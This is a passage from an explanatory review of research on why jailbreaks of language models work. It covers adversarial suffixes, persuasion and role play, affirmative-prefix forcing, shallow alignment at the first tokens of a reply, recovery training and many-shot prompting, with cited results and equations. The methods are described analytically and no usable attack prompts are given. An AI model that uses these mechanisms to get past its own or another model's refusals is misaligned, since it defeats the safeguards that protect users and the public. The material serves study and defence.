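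The explanation for the intervention's effect is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five replacements, and the last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misunderstood that concept. They also cite a 2023 study by Zou, Phan and colleagues in which models still represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks. A weaker representation of harm may therefore explain why the Developer Mode prompt works, but not why most other jailbreaks do.

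Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, combined 100 readable or encoded templates with 50 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on seven models from 2023 and 2024, making 35,000 attempts in total. They labelled each prompt for 37 features, such as its tone and length, and trained a program to infer a graph of causes and effects. In the graph, the direct causes of harmful answers included the type of encoding, a character with admirable traits, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information.

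A person can notice all of these features, unlike the patterns that the image theories describe. But the evidence that the features cause harmful answers is weaker than the word "causal" suggests. Nearly the same features appear as direct causes of refusals and warnings, so we can't tell from the list whether each one makes harmful answers more or less likely. The researchers checked their graph by shuffling the data, which reduced the number of links from 213 to 78. Shuffling destroys correlations as well as causal relationships, so this check can't distinguish between them. Rewriting prompts to strengthen the identified features raised attack success, which is better evidence, although a rewrite can change other things too.

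### Perplexity as a dividing line

The most obvious difference between the two kinds of attack is how natural the text looks. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−[log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)] / N),

where a language model supplies the probability of each token given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. GCG suffixes usually score far higher than natural text, so a filter can reject many of them without affecting persuasive prompts.

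The filter has to measure perplexity over short stretches of text, because an average over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. If 480 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 26.

High perplexity doesn't show why an attack works. A Base64 message looks as strange as a meaningless suffix, but it has an exact meaning, and the attack depends on the model decoding it. Some search methods also produce readable prompts. In a method called PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies.

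A token search can also reject candidates that look unnatural. On Llama 2, searches restricted to text with plausible short runs of words still outperformed PAIR. Such text can be meaningless as a whole, so this result doesn't show that suffixes work by persuasion. But it suggests that extreme perplexity is mostly a by-product of searching without any reward for fluency, and isn't necessary for the attack to work.

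### What each kind of attack costs

Attacks differ so much in the work they do per attempt that counting attempts is misleading. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, instead counted the arithmetic operations that each attack uses. They compared four families: optimization of the kind GCG performs, repeated rewriting by a language model, sampling many prompts and selecting among them, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts. For each, they fitted a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off, of the general form

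success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−compute/scale)).

Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more than optimization-based attacks for the same compute. They were also both highly successful and highly stealthy. To find out why, researchers compared how the two kinds of attack changed a prompt from the same starting state, and the prompting attacks made better progress. Attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests involving misinformation than on other harmful requests.

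Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found the same ranking. To succeed on half the requests to Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR needed 39 trillion, and a set of handwritten templates, including role play and encoding, needed 23 trillion. On a version with 0.5 billion parameters, the figures were 20, 15.5 and 8 trillion.

Attacking the larger model therefore took 20 times as much compute with GCG but only 2.8 times as much with the templates. Much of that difference comes from how compute was counted, so it is weak evidence that larger models resist suffixes better than persuasion. Running a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much compute, which accounts for most of GCG's increase. The templates' total grew less partly because it includes a judge model that stays the same size whatever the target.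 Success rates are more informative. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99 percent on the small model and 73 percent on the large one, while the templates' rate was 99 percent and 94 percent.

A more efficient attack doesn't necessarily exploit a different weakness, since a language model that writes prompts has already learned a great deal about what other models respond to. The effects of training are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

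| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, after learning to imitate good replies | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B with additional safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

In Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, every later stage made all three attacks more successful. We would expect this if the attacks exploited the same weakness, or if the later stages weakened refusal in general. In Qwen3-4B, additional safety training made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled GCG's success rate, which a single shared weakness cannot easily explain.

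However, the GCG figures come from searches of only ten steps, which test about 1,300 candidate prompts, a small fraction of the number tested in a typical GCG search. A longer search might have shown a different effect of the safety training.

Persuasion also depends on the attacker's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of models in which one played a human attacker and tried to jailbreak the other. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The longer version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025), recommends limiting models' persuasive and manipulative abilities for this reason. GCG involves no such skill, because it follows the same simple procedure whatever the target.

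### Misjudgment and misperception

An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier that labels it "cat" has failed to recognize what it shows. A chatbot that answers a request because of a false excuse seems to make a different kind of mistake, since it interprets the request well enough to answer it but gives the excuse too much weight.

The best argument for treating persuasion separately is that context can change the right answer. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a dangerous dose, and a chatbot should perhaps answer only the nurse, though it usually can't check who is asking. The image theories assume that the attacker's change doesn't alter the correct label, so a robust classifier ignores the change. That assumption holds for gibberish, which never provides a reason to comply, but not for arguments and roles, some of which do. A chatbot that ignored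 them all would be less useful, as Claude v1.3 was when it refused a harmless request because of the role play around it.

The case for a common theory starts with suffixes, which don't fit the idea of misperception well either. GCG leaves the request in plain language, and the model usually understands it, since it goes on to answer it. The suffix changes whether the model refuses. Persuasion, meanwhile, can involve something like misperception, as when the Developer Mode prompt made an illegal request resemble a programming task. If both kinds of attack ultimately move the activations away from refusal, a theory of how easily that happens would apply to both. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) takes this approach, treating GCG suffixes and readable optimized prompts as the same kind of bias on a model.

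The evidence suggests that persuasion and meaningless strings share a last step but reach it in different ways. Vectors taken from one kind of attack stop others, which would be hard to explain if the attacks had nothing in common. But attention hijacking is much stronger for GCG suffixes than for the handwritten jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested, and persuasion depends on the attacker's skill in a way that a token search does not. Geometry may help explain why a small change in the activations is enough to prevent a refusal, but explaining why a particular story produces that change requires an account of what the model learned about stories, roles and reasons.

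## Why the first words of a reply matter so much

Suffixes and persuasive prompts both succeed by preventing a refusal, and chatbots usually refuse in the first few words of a reply. GCG takes advantage of this by making only an affirmative prefix, such as "Sure, here is", more likely and leaving the rest to the model. The chance of a harmful reply that starts this way is

p(opening | prompt) × p(harmful continuation | prompt, opening).

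The affirmative objective targets only the first factor, the probability that the model begins to comply. It works if the second factor is already large, meaning that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. An image classifier has no second factor, because it produces its label in one step. The image theories may therefore help explain how a suffix changes the first few tokens of a reply, but not why those tokens can lead to an answer several hundred tokens long.

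### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly at the first few tokens of its reply. They call this shallow alignment. In an extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but give the rest of the answer a probability of 1 once that token is in place. The whole answer would have a probability of 0, so the model would pass an ordinary safety test, but anyone who could set the first token would get the answer.

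To see how closely real models resemble this case, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. They fed these answers, token by token, to versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training. At each position they compared the two versions' predictions for the next token, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In both families the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

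Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When its reply began with five words of apology, a model without safety training was nearly as safe as one with it. In ordinary text, people who say they cannot help rarely go on to help, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a refusal the most likely opening and changing little else.

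Conversely, when the researchers began the safety-trained Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57 percent.

These results show that a shortcut exists. Qi and colleagues found better evidence that safety training relies on it when they tried to undo that training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 88.9 percent and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. When they penalized changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes, the same examples raised the rate to only 4.6 percent.

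In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected Llama 2's refusals of 50 harmful requests and found that all of them began with "I" and 96 percent began with "I cannot fulfill". They built a defence that picks the first token of every reply from the model's usual refusal openings, then lets the model continue normally. They report that it greatly reduced harmful output under several kinds of jailbreak. For Llama 2 the supplied token is just "I", which could also begin a compliant reply. The defence may work because safety training also shaped what follows "I", or simply because it prevents the reply from starting with "Sure".

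### Why training concentrates on the opening

When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score before the softmax is −(1 − p). The gradient on the score therefore has size 0.9 if the first token of the refusal has a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for a later token that already has a probability of 0.99.

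Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this observation into a theorem. They say that a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of replies if, for any ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which

p_base(next token of the reply | request, first t tokens) > 1 − ε, for every t > t_c.

The theorem assumes that, for both refusals and harmful answers, the model becomes almost certain of each word after some position t_c in the reply. Any finite reply meets this condition trivially if t_c is its last position, so the theorem is informative only when t_c comes early.

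The proof starts from the matrix A, which records how much each token's probability changes when any token's score changes. All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum. This gives

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of all the tokens, p is the probability of the actual next token, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. With ε = 0.01, ‖A‖ is below about 0.14. When the model is almost certain of a token, changing its scores hardly changes its probabilities.

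Lyu and colleagues then analyze gradient descent over many steps, both for imitation of refusals and for direct preference optimization. At positions after t_c, each step's contribution to the gradient is at most of order √ε, and the model's predictions stay close to those of the base model. The assumption also covers harmful answers, so training barely changes the model's tendency to continue them. The theorem requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the weights can move in total, so part of this stability comes from assuming that training is brief.

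Real models satisfy the main assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off near 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound on ‖A‖² is 1, which every softmax satisfies. An average probability of 0.5 also implies an average gradient of 0.5 on the correct token's score, however much the probabilities vary between tokens. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal of 325 tokens, and in refusals that long the later tokens together could produce far more gradient than the opening.

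Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many different words could express the same thing. This suggests a weaker claim: the model still learns from later tokens how to word a refusal, but not whether to refuse. The theorem doesn't prove that claim, because it treats all changes in probability alike.

A second theorem distinguishes wording from harm. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training in which a judge scores the harm of a finished reply and a penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Let h_t be the harm to expect after the first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

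average of Cov(h_t, ∇ log p(token t | earlier tokens)).

If the first k tokens settle whether the reply is harmful, no later token changes h_t, and this covariance is zero at every later position. Training at those positions then teaches the model nothing about avoiding harm, even though the model could still give many wordings of the rest of its refusal similar probabilities. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so longer training would not deepen it.

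The covariance is exactly zero only if nothing after the first k tokens can change the judge's verdict. A model that begins by agreeing might still refuse later, so later tokens can matter. But the gradient averages over the model's own replies, so if only one in 10,000 begins by agreeing, those replies have almost no influence on training. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation informally, and add that people who write example replies for a model to imitate don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it.

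The training data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the structure of the loss, in which early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments on finished models cannot distinguish between them.

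### Teaching a model to turn back

If a model has never seen a reply that starts badly and ends in a refusal, a bad start is strong evidence of how the reply will end. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, model this by treating a chatbot's replies as a mixture of safe and harmful ones that differ from the first few tokens. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after the opening = odds before × p(opening | harmful) / p(opening | safe).

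Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and that "Sure" begins half of the harmful replies but only one in 10,000 of the safe ones. A reply that begins with "Sure" then has an 83 percent chance of being harmful. If one in ten safe replies began with "Sure" before turning into a refusal, that chance would be 0.5 percent.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on such replies. They took 256 harmful requests, followed each with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse from that point. They also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers, to preserve its usefulness. The table gives attack success rates in percent. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are two sets of harmful requests.

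| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varying how the software samples tokens, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training also made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, as the researchers intended. The model became slightly less useful, winning 49.5 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8 percent.

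Extra safety training alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a similar experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary refusals of the same requests, and attacks that started its reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer still succeeded 75 percent of the time. Training the model to recover from such openings reduced the success rate to 4 percent.

Young's theory explains this effect by adding a penalty for failing to switch to a refusal. At positions where the usual objective gives no signal, the penalty adds a fixed amount, β, to the log-odds that the model's next token begins a refusal. If the base model would begin a refusal 1 percent of the time, β = 5 raises that to 60 percent. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the prediction after each possible opening separately, which is impossible in a real network because the predictions share weights.

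Lyu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a model comply later in a reply, even after it has started to refuse, so a lack of depth cannot be the whole problem. After Llama 2 was trained to recover from bad openings, these later attacks still succeeded 18 to 34 percent of the time, depending on how much harmful text the attacker supplied. When it was trained to recover from harmful text anywhere in a refusal, they succeeded 3 to 6 percent of the time.

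This broader training did not clearly improve resistance to harmful openings. Llama 2 did about equally well with either kind of training, and Gemma-2-9B did worse with the broader kind. Training on a few kinds of bad start therefore doesn't seem to teach a model to recover from bad starts in general.

The broader training also cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. The baseline was the original model, not one trained only on bad openings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wider range of positions contributed.

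### When the opening does not settle the reply

An affirmative opening makes compliance much more likely, but a model can still agree and then decline. The original Llama 2 avoided giving a harmful answer in 43 percent of cases even when the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply were supplied. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attacks on the same model also sometimes produced the target opening without getting the model to comply.

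Suffixes also do more than produce an opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the affirmative prefix themselves, most of their attacks still depended on the suffix. The suffix must therefore also affect the second factor, the probability of a harmful continuation. GCG doesn't optimize this probability directly, though a state that favours compliance would raise both factors.

Recovery training also suggests that GCG's suffixes do more than produce an affirmative opening. It nearly eliminated the success of attacks that supply an opening, but only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI. If producing an opening were all the suffixes did, a model that had learned to refuse after a bad opening should have resisted them about as well.

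What an attacker actually wants is a high total probability of harmful replies, summed over every possible opening:

Σ p(opening | prompt) × p(harmful continuation | prompt, opening).

A search that maximizes the probability of one fixed opening can do badly by this standard. Suppose one suffix produces its target opening 90 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those replies are harmful. Another suffix produces a different target opening only 60 percent of the time, but 90 percent of those replies are harmful. The first suffix has the lower loss, but it succeeds through its opening on only 27 percent of attempts, compared with 54 percent for the second.

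*AdvPrefix* (2024) explains why searches still target the opening of a reply. Estimating the total probability of harmful replies requires sampling many replies for each candidate prompt, and a judge may need to read hundreds of tokens to tell whether a reply is harmful. *AdvPrefix* therefore still forces an opening but selects several suitable ones for each request. The search has more freedom because the attacker doesn't need any particular wording.

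The choice of objective also affects what we can conclude from a failed attack. A model that has learned to say "Sure" and then refuse would defeat a search that aims only at "Sure", but it might still comply after some other opening. GCG's success rate may be lower after recovery training partly because its search targets an opening rather than compliance itself.

### Models that reason before they answer

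Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning models seldom use their reasoning to reconsider before they reply. They trained probes on four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to predict from the activation at the first reasoning token whether the final reply would be a refusal. Given one refused request and one answered request, the probes ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The first token's text was a much worse predictor, so the information was in the activation rather than the word the model had chosen.

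A decision that a probe can predict might still change. To test this, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled several continuations from each. If a share q of the continuations ends in refusal, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95 continuations in 100 reaching the same outcome. Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests. Where it did change outcomes, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

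Yet the reasoning does affect whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests and five replies from each line. Replies that followed the same reasoning agreed on whether to refuse more often than replies to the same request in general.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the opening of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied with the requests where the outcome varied most. For one request, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening sentence treated the question as the model's own, and 0 when a nearly identical sentence attributed the question to someone else. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, compliance or refusal was settled more gradually.

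The two studies are compatible if most requests are clear enough that the outcome is fixed before the model starts reasoning, while for a minority it depends on the first words of the reasoning, rather than those of the reply. The end of the reasoning can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in poorly aligned reasoning models, a measure of the tendency to refuse drops sharply just before the reply. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

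Training can spread the effect of alignment over more tokens. After a reasoning model was trained with the method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), its predictions on safety questions stayed far from the base model's throughout its reasoning and answer, but its predictions on general questions stayed close. High divergence only shows that the model writes something different at later positions, so it isn't by itself evidence that the model would recover from a bad start.

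*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the early decision explicit. Its models first assess the user's intent, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies to attacks spread over several messages rose from 60 to 90 percent. The model also refused more harmless requests, with the rate on one test rising from 30 to 54 percent.

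The changes from this training were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Removing the decision step did more damage than removing the assessment. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new decision. Ma and colleagues argue that their method removes the single weak point of shallow alignment, but this experiment suggests it moves that point to the decision. They replayed attacks prepared in advance, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who searched for prompts that change the decision.

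## Why hundreds of examples in a prompt can undo refusal

Safety training makes a refusal the most likely start of a reply to a harmful request, but that likelihood also depends on the rest of the prompt. An attacker can fill the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with such requests until the model is likely to comply too. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the success of this attack grows with the number of examples.

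The researchers used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They arranged these as an earlier conversation between a user and the chatbot under attack, added the request they wanted answered, and sent everything as one prompt. Claude 2.0, a chatbot from 2023, never complied after five examples but did so consistently after 256. On requests for help with misuse, the attack's success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no tests of traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

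Some later models resist these attacks better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks with 32 examples succeeded on about 10 percent of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on 64 percent of requests to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The examples don't have to cover the subject of the final request. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples from every other category of misuse, and the attack worked as well as with examples of deception. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the answer in advance, unlike someone who forces the model to produce an exact string.

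### A power law for examples

Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability of particular harmful replies, which shows whether an attack is making progress long before it succeeds. With n examples in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

−log p(harmful reply | n examples) = C · n^(−α) + K.

C determines how unlikely the reply is at the start, α determines how fast examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that remains however many examples are added. If K is 0, plotting the loss on the left against n on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α.

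Suppose that a model's loss on a harmful reply, meaning the negative natural log of the reply's probability, is C·n^(−α) after n examples, where C is 10 and α is 0.5. The probability of the reply is then 0.005 percent after one example, 0.7 percent after four, 8 percent after 16, 29 percent after 64 and 54 percent after 256. This smooth decline in the loss can look like a sudden collapse of safety to someone who only counts successful attacks.

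Ordinary safety training, whether by imitation of good replies or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but didn't flatten the slope. Training on harmless responses to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples had the same effect. In the illustration, doubling C to 20 raises the number of examples the attacker needs to reach 29 percent from 64 to 256. Halving α instead would raise it to 4,096. A defence that changes only the intercept works until context windows can hold the extra examples, and they have been growing quickly.

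An attacker can also reverse part of the shift in the intercept by combining the examples with another attack. Telling the model to begin its answer by agreeing, an attack that Wei and colleagues studied, raised the success rate at every prompt length. A GCG suffix helped greatly when there were no examples but much less in long prompts, perhaps because its effect depends on its exact position.

Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that α tended to grow with size, so larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

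### An attack without a perturbation

The image theories explain why a small change to an input can have a large effect, but a many-shot prompt is a large change. It may be thousands of times longer than the request, and anyone who reads it can see its purpose.

Capacity doesn't explain the need for so many examples either. At Fort's rate of 0.12 output tokens per token the attacker chooses, a 70,000-token prompt could determine about 8,400 tokens of output, far more than a jailbreak requires. Many-shot attackers don't run a search like GCG's, and they compensate with a longer prompt.

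The attack works through in-context learning, an ability that developers want. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia, logic and common sense. They suggest that the same mechanism produces both results. If so, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging the ability. Similar curves can have different causes, so this evidence is only suggestive. Anil and colleagues also analyzed simplified models of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Two different mechanisms of this kind produced power laws.

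The feature account comes closest to describing the attack. In ordinary text, a hundred answered questions predict that the next question will also be answered. But people can see this pattern, and a small edit can't easily reverse it, so it isn't a non-robust feature.

### Examples as evidence

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why examples have this effect. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different curve by assuming that a model treats examples as evidence about which behaviour the text calls for.

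Suppose that there are several possible behaviours. Behaviour m has a prior probability ρ_m, and an example like those in the prompt has probability P_m under it. By Bayes' rule, the weight of behaviour m after n such examples is proportional to ρ_m · P_mⁿ. Averaging over the behaviours gives the probability that the next answer continues the pattern:

p(next | n examples) = (ρ₁P₁ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₂P₂ⁿ⁺¹ + …) / (ρ₁P₁ⁿ + ρ₂P₂ⁿ + …).

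With only two behaviours, complying and refusing, this implies a simple rule for the odds:

odds of complying = prior odds × (P_comply / P_refuse)ⁿ.

If the prior odds of compliance are one in a million and each example is twice as likely under compliance as under refusal, the odds double with each example. They are about even after 20 examples, because 2²⁰ is about a million. After 10 examples the model would still comply only 0.1 percent of the time, and after 30 it would comply 99.9 percent of the time.

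| Prior odds of complying | Evidence per example | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 to 1 | 20 |
| One in a billion | 2 to 1 | 30 |
| One in a million | 1.1 to 1 | 145 |
| One in a billion | 1.1 to 1 | 217 |

If each example provides 2-to-1 evidence, an attack needs only ten more examples to overcome a prior a thousand times smaller. Weakening the evidence helps much more, and if the ratio were 1 to 1, no number of examples would work. Safety training that only lowers the prior therefore raises the number of examples an attack needs but doesn't prevent the attack. Raising the intercept in the power law has much the same effect.

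Real examples differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply the number of examples, n, by a fitted efficiency. This makes the law flexible enough to fit many curves, so it needs to be tested on whether it fits them better than rival laws do.

### How well the Bayesian law fits

The two laws differ most when there are many examples. Under the Bayesian law, if each example favors compliance by 2 to 1, the chance of refusal roughly halves with each example once compliance has become likely. Under the power law, it falls much more slowly. Predicting the later part of a curve from its beginning is therefore a better test than fitting the whole curve.

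Arora and colleagues ran this test on small transformers trained on artificial sequences from five known sources. They fitted each law to the first 5 percent of the points and predicted the rest. As a fraction of the average probability, the average error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law. When they fitted the laws to all the points, the Bayesian law had no advantage (0.028 against 0.027 for the power law). The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five sources, which matched the training data, so at least in this setting the parameters seem to mean what their names suggest.

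On seven real chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation. Most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, not that the models are Bayesian learners.

They then used the law to compare the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Safety training had lowered the prior for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, the fitted weight on each of these behaviours still approached 1 in both versions. Training had made the behaviours less likely at the start, but the model could still learn them from the prompt. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found about the slope using a different law and different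 models. However, the conclusion is inferred from the parameters of a law that fits real models no better than competing laws do.

In the small transformers, the effect depended on the training method. With little training, imitating a single favoured source mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimization also changed what the models had learned about the sources, including the favoured one.

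Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine the Bayesian account with the slower growth that the power law describes. In their model, evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples, and steering the activations shifts the prior:

log odds = prior term + a × (steering strength) + b × n^(1−α).

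They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. This is better evidence than a fit to one curve, because the fitted model had to predict how two separate interventions combine. Since the effects of steering and examples add up on the same scale, steering the activations slightly can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. However, the answers were only "yes" or "no", which are much simpler than a long harmful reply.

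A lower prior also gives more protection when evidence accumulates more slowly. If α is 0.5 and a model with prior odds of one in a million complies after 20 examples, one with prior odds of one in a billion complies after 45, rather than the 30 it would take if evidence accumulated at a constant rate.

### Whether a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already turned a similar idea into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

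P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good,

where w is the initial weight of the badly behaved component. Suppose that each sentence drawn from P_bad raises the log of the odds in its favour by more than β on average. Then some prompt of about

(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences brings the model's expected behaviour to within ε of that of the bad component. Only the logarithm of w matters, for the same reason as in the table above. With w at one in a million, evidence of 2 to 1 per sentence and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 25 sentences.

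A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs, but only roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to supply more text to overcome them.

The theorem applies only if the model can be written as a mixture that gives a fixed positive weight w to a harmful component, so the common summary, that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with nonzero probability, is too strong. If a model makes each sentence harmful with a probability of 1 percent, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that probability. A component that was always harmful would give a run of n harmful sentences a probability of 1, so a mixture containing it would give the run a probability of at least w. This model gives the run a probability of 0.01ⁿ, which falls below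 any fixed positive w when n is large enough.

The important assumption is therefore that the model contains a persistently harmful component that text can bring out, not merely that harm is possible. Many-shot attacks suggest that real chatbots behave roughly this way. The assumption would fail for a model that had learned in training to ignore harmful examples when deciding whether to comply.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on the chat version of Llama-2-13B. Since nobody can extract the true components from a model, they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable views and prompted the original with sentences the copy generated. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from their fitted values of w and β.

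This supports the mechanism more than the theorem's exact assumptions. The researchers used the same chat model as the good component when estimating β and as the whole mixture when testing convergence. The theorem needs the distance between the good and bad components to persist, but the chat model's distance from the bad copy stayed large in the first experiment and shrank towards zero in the second. Expressing disagreeable views is also a milder failure than giving dangerous instructions, and the theorem covers only the next sentence, not a complete answer.

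Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training could even make this kind of attack easier, because their estimate of β was five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. If training lowered w from one in a thousand to one in a billion but multiplied β by five, log(1/w)/β would fall by 40 percent. Anil and colleagues did not see the corresponding change in slope.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

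In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a long harmless text can make a model more willing to answer a harmful request, which should not happen if examples work as evidence. They combined each of 80 harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. Attack success rose from 23.7 to 58.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7 to 42.5 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 29 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a Mistral model it fell slightly, from 58 to 54.5 percent. That model refused less often as the text grew longer, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests.

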